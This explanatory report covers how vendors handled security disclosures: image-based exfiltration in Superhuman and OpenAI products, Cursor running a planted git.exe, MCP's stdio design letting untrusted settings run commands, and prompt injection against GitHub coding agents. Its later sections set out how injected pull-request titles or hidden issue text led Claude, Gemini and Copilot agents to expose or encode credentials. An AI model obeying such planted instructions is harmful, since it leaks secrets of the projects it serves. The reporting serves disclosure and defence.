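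Superhuman's flaw was technically much the same as those in Notion AI and OpenAI's logs, so vendors can accept reports of leaks through images. Superhuman may have found the decision easier because the stolen material included legal and medical emails. PromptArmor doesn't mention a platform when it describes reporting to Superhuman, so the company's staff may have read the first message themselves. But PromptArmor considered this response among the best it had seen to an AI vulnerability, so most vendors would presumably be slower.

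OpenAI could also have taken Superhuman's first step and disabled the risky feature. A vendor can do this in a day and work on the proper repair afterwards. Superhuman's customers temporarily lost something they used, but few developers would miss the ability to load strangers' images in a log.

Outside triagers can also judge reports correctly. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a leak in OpenAI's Codex that again used an image address to submit a Google Form. This time PromptArmor reported to OpenAI through HackerOne, which took 15 days to ask for more details and another eight to validate the flaw, whereas it had rejected the Notion report in five. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time PromptArmor published, a month after reporting it.

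After Bugcrowd closed the log report, OpenAI had reversed that decision, and in March it had explicitly invited reports of planted text that makes an agent leak data. OpenAI also said its own bounty teams would triage submissions to the new safety programme. The Codex report might have succeeded for any of these reasons, or because a different triager read it.

A vendor could keep outside triage and still avoid the worst of these errors by limiting which reports the platform may close alone. If a researcher shows private data arriving at an outside server, the triager could ask questions or mark the report as doubtful, but the vendor's engineers would make the final decision. People would sometimes fake such evidence to get attention, so the triager would first have to repeat the test with harmless data. Probably only a small share of reports would pass, and PromptArmor's two should have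 been among them.

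## Cursor: seven months without a fix

On 15 December 2025, the security company Mindgard told the maker of the code editor Cursor that opening a project folder on Windows could run a stranger's program. HackerOne reproduced the flaw a month later and delivered the report to the vendor, unlike PromptArmor's reports about Notion and OpenAI's logs, which did not get through. The vendor then stopped answering. Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026, and Cursor announced a fix in August.

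### A program named git.exe

Cursor is a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code. It relies on Git, a program that records changes to a project's code. When a user opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project's folder. If someone had put a program called git.exe there, Cursor ran it without requiring a click or showing a warning, and ran it repeatedly while the project stayed open.

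The program had the same access as the user, including to source code and cloud service keys. Developers routinely download other people's projects, known as repositories, so an attacker only had to publish one and wait for somebody to open it.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that Cursor probably ran "git" without specifying its location, in which case Windows also searches the current folder. Mindgard had not verified this. Garraghan was more certain that VS Code does not behave this way and that Cursor introduced the problem after copying VS Code's code.

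The attack involves no language model and works the same way every time, so nobody could plausibly call it a "model safety issue". The dispute was therefore mainly about who is responsible for what a user opens.

### From an unanswered email to publication

Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* includes a dated timeline. Mindgard emailed Cursor's security address on the day it found the flaw and asked three days later whether the message had arrived. Cursor promises to acknowledge reports within five business days. On 13 January, Mindgard still had no answer and asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor. Someone in the comments named the company's chief information security officer.

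The officer replied by email two days later. An automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bounty programme on HackerOne. The officer sent the invitation manually, and Mindgard resubmitted its report the same day.

On 16 January the report was closed as Informative and out of scope. Mindgard does not say whether HackerOne's triagers or Cursor's staff closed it. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report the same day. On 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details.

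HackerOne says a vendor typically takes four to ten days to assess a validated report, but Mindgard waited 25 weeks. It asked for updates on 16 February, 3 March and 1 April, and wrote to the security officer on 17 March. HackerOne also contacted Cursor and heard nothing either. On 1 June Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish. Mindgard's timeline doesn't list a direct warning to Cursor, which would have been an easy last attempt to get a response.

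Cursor was dealing with other reports during this time. On 13 February it published an advisory about a different flaw, involving Git, that the security company Novee had reported and Cursor had fixed. Cursor later said that it had reviewed Mindgard's report, decided it was out of scope and failed to tell Mindgard promptly. This is the most likely explanation for the silence, and it means Mindgard may have spent months waiting for a decision that Cursor had already made.

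Mindgard published exactly 180 days after submitting the report to HackerOne. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* then allowed researchers to publish as a last resort if the vendor had failed to provide a disclosure timeline for 180 days. But in the same guidelines, HackerOne made private programmes confidential by default and told researchers who intended to publish not to join them. Mindgard had first reported the flaw outside the programme and joined after Cursor's security officer sent it there, so it is unclear which rule should have applied.

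HackerOne narrowed the last resort on 27 July. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* now allow this option only if the vendor has ignored a formal request for disclosure for 180 days and the researcher has followed up at least every 30 days. Even then, the programme's own policy can forbid publication. Mindgard would probably not have qualified, because its timeline shows no contact between 1 April and 1 June. The new rules do not mention the Cursor case.

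### What the calculator proved

For its proof of concept, Mindgard renamed the Windows Calculator git.exe and placed it in a test project. When Mindgard opened the project in Cursor, Calculator windows kept appearing.

Making Cursor open a calculator was enough to show that an attacker could run almost any program as the Cursor user, because Windows would have given a password-stealing program the same permissions. Stealing data would have illustrated one consequence that nobody disputed, and Mindgard would have had to write harmful code and perhaps handle private files to do it.

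Mindgard had not checked whether Workspace Trust, an optional protection in Cursor, would have stopped the program. It also had not shown that the flaw was still there in July. Its last dated test, on 30 April, used version 3.2.16, and Garraghan confirmed that it had tested no newer version. By 10 July Cursor had reached version 3.11. Mindgard could have settled both points by repeating the calculator test on the July version, with Workspace Trust on and then off.

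The calculator demonstration also did not show whether criminals were using the flaw, and a demonstration in which the researcher stole data would not have shown this either. CISA's assessment, attached to VulnCheck's CVE record *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), lists only a proof of concept.

Rehberger had responded to OpenAI's refusal by demonstrating a more serious result. That approach would probably not have changed Cursor's decision, because Cursor objected that the demonstration began with a malicious file already in the folder, as any demonstration of this flaw would. Cursor did not deny that the planted program ran.

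### Mindgard's interest in publicity

Mindgard sells automated testing of AI systems and other AI security services, so finding a flaw in a famous product is good advertising. It twice promotes such testing in its disclosure, although this flaw had nothing to do with a model. The prospect of publicity gives such a company a reason to publish and to make a flaw sound as serious as possible. It explains the seven-month wait less well, although the long silence also made the story more newsworthy.

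Some of Mindgard's wording goes further than its evidence. The company called the flaw "critical", while VulnCheck rated it 8.8 out of 10, which counts as high. In its disclosure, Mindgard said the flaw remained in the "latest tested version" but did not mention that the test was ten weeks old.

Mindgard also gave two counts of the releases Cursor had shipped without a fix. In its disclosure, Mindgard wrote "197+ new versions" in one passage and more than 70 in another. In a later reply to Cursor, it wrote nearly 200. Mindgard does not explain the difference, but both counts could be right if they measure different things.

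Cursor distributes its editor through two channels, "latest" and "stable", and each numbered version can have many builds. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026), part of a website that tracks releases, records that the stable channel jumped from 3.11.19 to 3.11.25 on 15 July and from 3.13.10 to 3.13.21 on 27 July. Some of the skipped numbers may be builds that Cursor offered only on the "latest" channel or never released. Counting every build over the seven months might plausibly give 197, or almost one a day, while counting only stable releases might give about 70, or one every three days.

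A difference in the periods covered probably doesn't explain the gap between 70 and 197. The smaller figure appears in a passage about Cursor's silence after January, so it might leave out the five weeks before HackerOne delivered the report. But that would shorten the period by only about a sixth, and 70 is just over a third of 197.

Mindgard ran no tests after April, so neither figure is a count of versions it found to be vulnerable. But even by the lower figure, Cursor had dozens of opportunities to ship a fix.

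Readers can accept Mindgard's main claims without trusting Mindgard, because Cursor itself described the conditions under which the flaw worked, admitted that it had not replied promptly, and eventually changed the code. Cursor also had a commercial reason to play down the risk.

### Cursor's answer

In Cursor's first public response, a spokesperson told the security news site Dark Reading that the company was "addressing this and will get back to Mindgard" (Rudra, *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, 2026). On 15 July Cursor posted a fuller statement on its forum, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), which at that point did not promise a fix.

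Cursor said the report was out of scope for its bounty because the company follows a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring into the editor, and Cursor gives them controls to manage the risk. Flaws that depend on malicious material already being in the editor generally fall outside the programme. For customers who expect to open malicious repositories, Cursor recommended Workspace Trust, which opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode.

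In its statement, Cursor also stressed that the conditions were narrow, since the attack needed Windows and a file named exactly git.exe in the project's top folder. On the months of silence, it conceded that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and said it was changing its process.

The argument about responsibility has some merit, because many developers open a stranger's project in order to run it, and a malicious project can do its damage then anyway. Cursor was not the only vendor with this view. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, by the security company Cymulate, describes the same kind of flaw in several AI coding tools, including Cursor's command-line version. According to The Hacker News, none of the four vendors below had shipped a fix by 4 June 2026.

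| Tool | Vendor's response to Cymulate |
|---|---|
| Cursor CLI | Closed as Informative after eight days |
| OpenAI's Codex desktop app | Closed as Not Applicable |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | Paid a bounty, then lowered the severity to "low" |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Accepted as valid |

OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who can replace git.exe already has access to the system. But in the attack Cymulate reported, the victim downloads the file as part of a project, so the attacker needs no earlier access. Cursor's point about the exact file name is also weak, because the attacker chooses the name. The attack works only on Windows, which does reduce the number of people at risk.

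### Mindgard's reply on consent, defaults and earlier fixes

In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard answered that users can share responsibility only for decisions they can see. Developers open unfamiliar repositories to review a change, investigate a bug or decide whether to trust the code. They expect to be able to read the files without running them, but Cursor ran the program before they could look.

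Cursor's treatment of its own AI agent supports Mindgard's argument. By default, the agent needs the user's approval before it runs a terminal command, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. Yet Cursor did not require approval to run a program supplied by a stranger. The shared-responsibility argument is more reasonable for MCP servers, because Cursor asks the user to approve each connection.

Workspace Trust was a poor substitute for a warning. Cursor ships with it turned off, and the same documentation says that restricted mode "breaks AI features" and recommends a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. Mindgard added that the protection ends once a user marks a folder as trusted.

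Oasis Security warned in September 2025, three months before Mindgard's report, that with Cursor's Workspace Trust setting off, a malicious project could start a task as soon as a developer opened it (The Hacker News, 2025).

Mindgard also noted that Cursor had not publicly demonstrated that Workspace Trust would block the planted program. The doubt was reasonable, because in GitHub's Copilot CLI a planted git.exe ran before the user saw the folder trust prompt.

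Mindgard's most persuasive evidence is that other developers had already fixed the same mistake. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, a tool that handles logins for Git, could run a malicious git.exe from inside a repository while downloading that repository. Blaze Information Security demonstrated the flaw with a renamed calculator program. The flaw received a CVE, and the tool's developers fixed it. Mindgard lists similar fixes in GitPython, Git LFS and two graphical tools for Git. The usual fix is to run Git only from a trusted location, never from the project folder.

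These precedents show that engineers knew how to prevent this attack, though they don't prove that vendors are responsible for every malicious file. Users are unlikely to miss anything the fix removes, since hardly anyone wants an editor to run a copy of Git that came with a stranger's project. Mindgard accepted that Cursor could decide what its bounty covered, but argued that whether to protect customers was a separate question.

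### The repair and the missing advisory

In August 2026 Cursor added an update to its forum statement. The editor now finds Git on its own, runs it from a checked location and rejects any copy in the folder the user has opened. This is essentially the remedy Mindgard had described. Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The update appears below the original text, which still calls the report out of scope.

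The date of the fix is less clear. A customer wrote in the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that press reports quoted a Cursor spokesperson saying the company addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. But the stable channel was still on 3.13.21 on 27 July, and had moved through 3.13.25 by 31 July, when Tech Dev Notes recorded the next release.

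Engineers may have changed the code on 13 July and released the change later, or an earlier version may already have contained the fix. If Cursor started the fix before Mindgard published, publication did not prompt it, though Mindgard's June warning to HackerOne or questions from journalists might have. Cursor's 15 July statement would then have failed to tell customers what they most needed to know, that a fix was already under way or finished.

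The customer who started the thread was asking because their security team had paused the use of Cursor after the disclosure and would not accept press articles as proof of a fix. An internal test suggested that a planted git.exe no longer ran even with Workspace Trust off, but Cursor's staff at first only linked to the July statement. They later confirmed that the code had changed, and Cursor promised to work on how it communicates such issues.

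Cursor had published 33 security advisories by 15 July, none of them about this flaw. That day the security company VulnCheck reserved CVE-2026-63093, which it published two days later with credit to Mindgard. VulnCheck's record names version 3.2.16, the last one Mindgard had tested, and its advisory covers versions up to that one. An administrator who relied on the advisory could wrongly conclude that version 3.11 was safe. Cursor was much better placed to identify the affected versions.

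Cursor has kept Workspace Trust off by default. In September, its documentation still contained the instructions that Tech Dev Notes (2026) had copied in June. The August update covers only "IDE operations", meaning the editor. It does not mention Cursor's command-line tool, where Cymulate had found the same kind of flaw.

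## The Model Context Protocol: a design its maker declined to change

In January 2026 the security company OX Security reported a problem with MCP to Anthropic. MCP lets an application start a program by running whatever command is in its settings, and OX had found products in which strangers could write those settings. Cursor could repair its git.exe flaw by changing one editor, but it was less clear who should fix this problem. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. It added a caution to its security guidance but did not change the design, and OX published its findings on 15 April.

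### How a setting becomes a command

An MCP server is a program that gives an AI application a tool, such as access to a calendar or a weather service. Some servers run on remote computers, while others run on the same machine as the application, and the application must start those.

If a user wants a weather tool, the application's settings might contain the command `python` and the file name `weather.py`. The application passes both to an MCP software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code developers use to build on the protocol. The SDK asks the operating system to run the command, then exchanges messages with the new program through its standard input and output (stdio).

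The SDK runs the command without checking that it will start an MCP server. If the settings contain a command that deletes files, the files are deleted before the application reports that it couldn't connect. Whoever controls the settings can therefore run any program the application has permission to run. The protocol's maintainers described this as "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in notes from a meeting on 31 March, which Cantina quotes.

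A developer who writes the settings on her own laptop gains no new power from this, since she could run the same command herself. The risk arises when someone else can change the settings. On a website that lets customers connect their own tools, a customer may be able to enter a command that runs on the company's server. In a coding editor, text planted on a web page can cause the AI agent to edit the settings file on the programmer's computer.

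### The products OX tested

OX Security began its research in November 2025 and sent more than 30 private reports to the makers of MCP software. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* presents the results as one flaw at the core of the protocol, though attackers would have reached it differently in each product.

LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, was among the most exposed. Anyone who could reach a LangFlow server could get a session token without logging in, then add an MCP server with a command of their choice. OX Security found 915 LangFlow servers on the public internet. It reported the flaw on 11 January and followed up repeatedly before LangFlow's maintainers acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

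Letta, a platform for building AI agents, offered its customers only remote MCP servers. But the code behind the settings page still accepted local ones, and OX used this to run a command on Letta's production servers. In the coding editor Windsurf, text planted on a web page could make the agent add an MCP server to the settings, and Windsurf started it without asking the user.

Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already guarded against the danger by allowing only a short list of commands and removing special characters. OX got around these restrictions in one step because some of the permitted commands can start other programs.

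OX's first CVE table covered ten products but contained only nine different numbers, because OX had given two products the same one. The table listed three products as patched, one as having added a warning, and the other six only as "reported". OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* later corrected the duplicate and brought the total to twelve. It also lists five CVEs for similar flaws that other people had reported separately in 2025 and 2026.

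OX ran commands on Letta's and five other live platforms with paying customers. This showed that the flaw affected working businesses as well as test installations, but it was riskier than testing on OX's own machines.

OX also submitted a harmless test entry to eleven marketplaces where developers look for MCP servers, and nine published it. According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, only GitHub rejected the entry, and Cline did not respond. The result is worrying, but it mostly concerns a different problem, because someone who installs a malicious server runs its code even if the protocol restricts which commands can start it. Marketplaces would have to review submissions to prevent that.

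### The estimate of 200,000 servers

OX claimed in its headline that the design exposed "up to 200K servers". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that OX found about 7,000 servers on public internet addresses and extrapolated the total "from that ratio", without saying what the ratio compared. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog whose author promotes his own product for securing agents, gives the exact count as 7,374, from the search engine Shodan. The estimate is about 27 times that count.

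It does not show how many servers a stranger could take over. Even the smaller number is hard to interpret. OX calls those servers "publicly accessible", VentureBeat describes them as having stdio active, and flyingpenguin writes that OX confirmed they were vulnerable. A server can be accessible and use stdio without being vulnerable, as long as its owner wrote the command and nobody else can change it. A program that communicates only through stdio has no network address of its own, so a scan would find the web application around it but might not reveal who can edit the settings. Most of the 200,000 were not in the scan. If they are on private networks, an outside attacker would first need another way in.

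Others also stated the estimate more firmly than OX did. OX wrote "up to" 200,000, bdtechtalks wrote "more than 200,000 public servers potentially exposed", and VentureBeat ended its article by writing that OX had "documented" 200,000. OX could replace the estimate with a measurement by asking the owners of a random sample of the 7,374 servers for permission to test them.

OX's other large number, 150 million downloads, has similar problems. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, for a total of 152 million. FastMCP depends on the SDK, so one installation can count twice, and automated systems may download the same package many times. OX's case is stronger without these totals, since it found the same mistake in the work of many separate teams.

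### What Anthropic and the others answered

Anthropic had issued no separate public statement by 1 May, according to VentureBeat, so its answer is known only through OX Security. In its main post, OX quotes a single word, "expected", and adds in its own words that Anthropic considers checking inputs the developer's responsibility. flyingpenguin reproduces a longer reply, in which Anthropic called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and said it believed the design "does represent a secure default". That reply does not mention developers' responsibility, so OX may have been paraphrasing something else Anthropic wrote.

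Other companies and projects gave similar answers, as reported by flyingpenguin and, for Microsoft, bdtechtalks.

| Company or project | Answer to OX |
|---|---|
| LangChain | The application's author must check input from untrusted sources |
| FastMCP | Not a vulnerability, because the specification calls for starting a process |
| Microsoft | Expected behaviour, by design |
| Cursor | By design, because the user must accept the change to the settings |
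| Google (Gemini CLI) | A known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon |

Unlike the others, Google conceded that there was an issue by calling it a known one. Cursor based its answer on the user's approval, a standard it had applied before. Cantina describes an earlier flaw that let planted text add an MCP server to Cursor's settings and run it. Cursor published an advisory and stopped the agent from changing such settings files without approval.

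OX found that several coding tools asked for permission to edit the settings file, but that a user could agree without knowing what the new entry would do. MCP's own guidance requires more of applications that offer one-click installation of local servers. They must show the exact command, identify it as dangerous and obtain explicit consent. The user faces the same risk when an agent edits the file, though a vendor could argue that such an edit isn't a one-click installation.

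Anthropic changed its security guidance nine days after OX first contacted it on 7 January. The new text advised caution with stdio adapters, the components that connect applications to local servers. OX told VentureBeat that the change "didn't fix anything", while Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called it a meaningful step. The warning may help developers who read it avoid the mistake in new products, but it helps products that already contain the mistake only if somebody goes back to check them.

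### Whether a change at the root would have worked

OX argued that a single change to the official SDKs would instantly protect every product built on them. It proposed several versions of this change, and its own findings count against one of them.

That version was a list of allowed commands, which Flowise already had. Developers often start MCP servers with general-purpose programs such as `python`, which can run almost anything. Allowing these programs means the list blocks very little, but excluding them would stop many ordinary servers from starting. OX cites Flowise as evidence that developers cannot solve the problem by filtering, but the same filter would probably have failed in Anthropic's SDK too.

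OX also suggested that developers define the permitted servers in advance and let users choose among them by name. A visitor to LangFlow could then select "weather" but not supply a command. This would work well for a company that offers a fixed set of tools, but less well for LangFlow and coding editors, whose users want to connect tools that the makers did not choose. Those products would need a way to add servers to the list, and an attacker might use it too. In Windsurf, the agent could already write to the settings file.

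The most practical proposal came from OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who told bdtechtalks that the SDK could block arbitrary commands unless the developer set an option whose name made the danger clear. This might have protected Letta, which did not offer its customers local servers and so had little reason to turn the option on. LangFlow did offer them, so its developers would presumably have turned it on and stayed vulnerable.

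Developers might also soon copy the flag without thinking about it, because the SDK would have to require it in every program that starts a local server. The SDK receives a command as plain text, which doesn't show whether the developer or a stranger typed it. Even so, a security team could search its code for the flag and review each use.

These changes would have protected a product only after its maker had adopted the new SDK and, if the product ran on users' own machines, after the users had updated it.

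According to VentureBeat, the case for leaving the SDK alone is that restricting commands would either break stdio, whose purpose is to start local programs, or move the attack into the program that stdio starts. This is a good argument against a list of allowed commands but a weaker one against a flag, which would leave the function intact and require developers to add one line. Existing programs would stop working with the new SDK until somebody added that line, which is a real drawback for a popular standard. But the maintainers accepted this kind of disruption for other purposes a few months later, when they warned on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the July version of the protocol contained breaking changes.

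### Who owns a flaw that exists only in combination

The SDK runs the command it receives, as documented, and a settings page that lets users add tools is an ordinary feature. A stranger can take over the server only when a developer connects the two without restricting who can use the page, so each maker can reasonably blame the other.

The security company ARMO defended the protocol by arguing that stdio is no more dangerous than installing a software package, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. The comparison holds for a developer who installs a server on her own laptop, but not for a public website that runs commands its visitors supply. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy has a similar limit. It says that a malicious local server can already run code "by virtue of being run" and warns that stdio "is not a sandbox",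 but in LangFlow's case the attacker was the person who chose to run the program.

The application's maker is therefore mainly responsible for a vulnerability like LangFlow's, because it decides who can open the settings page and what they can enter there. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT released patches without waiting for a new SDK. Anthropic has good reason to say that developers can build secure products on the existing design.

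Its description of that design as a "secure default" is less convincing. The description is partly right, because strangers cannot connect directly to a server that communicates only through stdio. But a default matters most to developers who haven't thought about the danger, and for them the SDK runs whatever it receives. Rees argued that when so many independent teams fail in the same way, the fault is no longer only theirs, and that "guidance is not an architectural control". The maintainers of a shared component can see this pattern across products and change the default for everyone. They could add a flag without conceding that the old behaviour was a vulnerability.

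OX directed its criticism at Anthropic alone, but it is also less clear than OX's report suggests who would have to agree to such a change. Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware notes, a month before OX made contact. As the design's creator, Anthropic could still have argued for a change.

### The protocol since April

The maintainers released a major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) begins with the removal of sessions and of the opening exchange in which an application and a server agreed on how to communicate. These changes make it easier to run remote servers at large scale. Removing the opening exchange does not address OX's complaint, because the operating system runs the command before the two programs exchange any messages.

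The revision also strengthened the rules for logging in to remote servers. The internet infrastructure company Akamai found that the revision removed some old risks but gave developers more to check, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). For example, the application now keeps information about a task in progress that the server used to keep, and an attacker might alter it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to developers. OX had objected to the same arrangement in April.

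A safer way to start local servers is not an obvious priority for the next version. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published on 22 August, lists five priority areas, including agent identity and stronger protection for connections over the web. None of the five headings mentions starting local programs, though work on the SDKs could include it. The protocol's new deprecation policy, which gives developers 12 months' notice, would let the maintainers introduce a restricted launch function and retire the old one gradually.

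### Alt Security's findings in November

On 25 November, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Developers had fixed the five that Alt had made public, but many of those it had reported privately still had no fix. People did the initial research, then Alt used an AI testing tool to speed up the search. Yuval Elbar, one of the researchers, said it took three days.

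One flaw was in a server that lets AI assistants operate Amazon's cloud services. Alt bypassed some of its authentication checks and performed unauthorised operations in a test account. Amazon Web Services confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on 27 October, advised users to upgrade and thanked Elbar. Alt found three more flaws in a tool for working with code repositories. These flaws could expose source code and passwords in some installations. Another flaw, in the AI platform Ruflo, could expose private networks.

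Despite the article's headline, the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems. Alt's co-founder Noa Hen said the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, and did not blame any one company. The public examples support her. For instance, a stricter rule about starting local programs would not have fixed the authentication checks in Amazon's server.

Amazon's response also shows that a vendor can more easily accept a report when its product fails to work as designed. The server that Elbar tested was supposed to block unauthorised operations and failed to, so Amazon could not plausibly call the result expected. OX Security says Amazon dismissed its findings about a different tool as expected behaviour, but that tool ran commands, as Amazon had designed it to do.

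The private reports are harder to assess because Matthews does not say when Alt sent them or how the developers responded. Some of the unfixed flaws may have been reported only days earlier, and others months earlier. Hen said companies receive so many security warnings that they cannot fix everything. If a testing tool can find flaws in a few days, small teams that maintain MCP servers may receive reports faster than they can fix the flaws, even when they agree with every report.

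## Coding agents on GitHub: bounties paid, users not told

Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid the researcher Aonan Guan and his colleagues for showing that a stranger could make the companies' coding agents reveal a project's passwords. But none of the three had issued a CVE or a public advisory when Guan published the findings in April 2026. Guan said he knew some users were still running a vulnerable version, and without an advisory they might never find out.

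### How the agents published their own secrets

GitHub hosts software projects and the discussions around them. On a public project, an outsider can usually open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a code change. Projects can use a service called GitHub Actions to run programs automatically when this happens. These programs often need secrets, such as the key to a paid AI model, and the temporary computer that runs them holds those secrets while they work.

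Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review is one such program. It uses Claude to look for security flaws in a pull request and posts the findings as a comment. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) explains that the program copied the pull request's title straight into Claude's instructions. Guan wrote a command into a title, and Claude ran it and posted the output as a "security finding".

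Guan's first command was harmless. After he reported the flaw in October 2025, Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal credentials, according to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. Guan showed that it could, and Claude's next comment contained an Anthropic key and a GitHub access token.

A leak through images needs a server to receive the data, but here the secret appeared on the same GitHub page where Guan had planted the text. The secret was a key that Anthropic had issued, so the company could check that Claude had not made it up. Lyons notes that an attacker could afterwards change the title back to an innocent one, close the pull request and delete the comment. A copy of the output also went into GitHub's logs, which few people read.

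Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action responded to an issue by posting its own Gemini key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues people assign to it, was better protected. GitHub removed secrets from the commands the agent ran, scanned its code for secrets before publication and restricted the sites it could contact. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub's website does not display. Copilot then collected credentials from other programs on the same computer, encoded them and put them in a file in a pull request. The scanner did not recognise the encoded credentials, and the network restrictions did not stop the pull request because Copilot had to be able to send its work to GitHub.

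These tests do not show how many projects were at risk. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of a project. Anthropic's suggested setup kept that default, so an outsider's pull request would normally have had no access to secrets. Guan says some projects override the default but does not estimate how many. The default covers only pull requests, so it would not have protected projects whose Gemini agent answered issues.

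### What each vendor paid

| Agent | Severity (out of 10) | First decision | Payment | Vendor's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 9.3, later 9.4 | Asked for a stronger demonstration | $100, November 2025 | Blocked one command and added a warning |
| Gemini CLI Action | Unknown | Unknown | $1,337, date unknown | Unknown |
| Copilot Agent | Unknown | Closed as Informative | $500, March 2026 | Considering further restrictions |

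Guan's own account confirms all three payments, including Google's, which The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* called undisclosed.

Anthropic paid $100, surprisingly little for a flaw it rated near the top of the severity scale. Its current bounty rules list the same sum for reports that lead only to a new warning in the documentation, and Anthropic mostly treated Guan's report that way. It told him the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added a similar notice to the instructions. It also changed the code to block the command he had used, but Guan objected that another command would give the same result.

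Another researcher received far more for flaws with a lower severity score. In January 2026, RyotaK of the security company GMO Flatt Security reported that outsiders could trigger Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub, and use it to take over projects, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic rated his findings 7.8 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for ways to bypass its fixes, according to *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026). The two scores may come from different versions of the scale, but the payments did not depend on severity alone. Anthropic may have paid more because the flaws threatened its own code.

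GitHub at first told Guan that the Copilot flaw was "a known issue" and that it had been unable to reproduce it. Both could be true, since a vendor can know about a weakness and still fail to repeat a particular attack, but neither statement settled whether GitHub had meant to keep the secrets out of reach. Guan then examined Copilot's code and found the filter, along with the list of secrets it was supposed to remove. Because this evidence showed that a protection GitHub had built did not work, GitHub reopened the report and paid him, though it still described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

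### Who misses the fix

A project that uses one of these programs names it in a settings file, and can either follow the newest version or "pin" a particular one. Anthropic's suggested setup for Claude Code Security Review follows the newest code, so projects that copied it received the change automatically. A pinned project keeps running the old code until somebody edits the file.

Users often pin versions as a precaution. With RyotaK's attack, someone could have taken over Claude Code Action and added malicious code. Every project that followed the newest version would have run it, while projects pinned to an older version would have been safe. Without advisories, the users who took this precaution are the ones who miss security fixes.

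Security scanners are supposed to help users by comparing their software with databases of advisories, which list the affected versions. A scanner can't find a match if the vendor publishes nothing. A CVE alone might not have solved this for Claude Code Security Review, because Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* page shows no published releases, so there are no version numbers to compare. Anthropic could have started numbering releases, or identified the repaired code in an advisory for people to read.

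Users with the latest code also needed to be told, because Anthropic's change blocked one command and the company mainly advised projects to require a maintainer's approval before the program runs on an outsider's pull request. Projects that had installed the program before November had little reason to reread the instructions.

RyotaK found a similar problem in an example settings file that Anthropic provided for Claude Code Action. The file let any GitHub user trigger the agent. Many projects had copied it, and updating the agent would not correct their copies. He reported this on 17 January 2026. A month later, attackers exploited a similar mistake at Cline, which makes another coding agent.

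### Advisories since April

Google and Anthropic have since published advisories for related flaws, but neither advisory credits Guan's team or describes its attack. GitHub appears to have published nothing comparable for Copilot Agent.

Google's advisory came on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) covers two weaknesses in Gemini CLI and its GitHub program, rated 10 out of 10 for severity. One let planted text run commands the user had tried to forbid. Google credited researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security, told users with pinned versions to upgrade and asked everyone to review their settings. Google did not say whether the update would stop Gemini from posting its key. A CVE followed on 24 June, according to *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

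Anthropic's advisory of 10 June concerns a flaw in Claude Code Action that let a malicious settings file in a pull request run code and expose secrets. Anthropic advised users with pinned versions to update and told the others that they already had the fix (GitHub Advisory Database, *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, 2026). Guan wanted the same kind of notice for the flaw he reported in Claude Code Security Review, which had a higher severity score (9.4) than the June flaw (5.3).

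The June advisory lists versions before 1.0.74 as affected, but RyotaK says Anthropic had fixed the vulnerabilities he found as of version 1.0.94. A scanner using only the advisory would approve version 1.0.80, which may lack some of those fixes.

Microsoft found another leak in Claude Code Action in April. Anthropic had begun removing secrets from the commands Claude ran, partly because of RyotaK's reports, but Claude's file-reading tool could still reach them. Guan had already warned that blocking individual commands was "whack-a-mole". Microsoft reported the leak on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. Microsoft (2026) published the version number and advice for users a month later, but mentioned no CVE.

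### Silent fixes to Claude Code's sandbox

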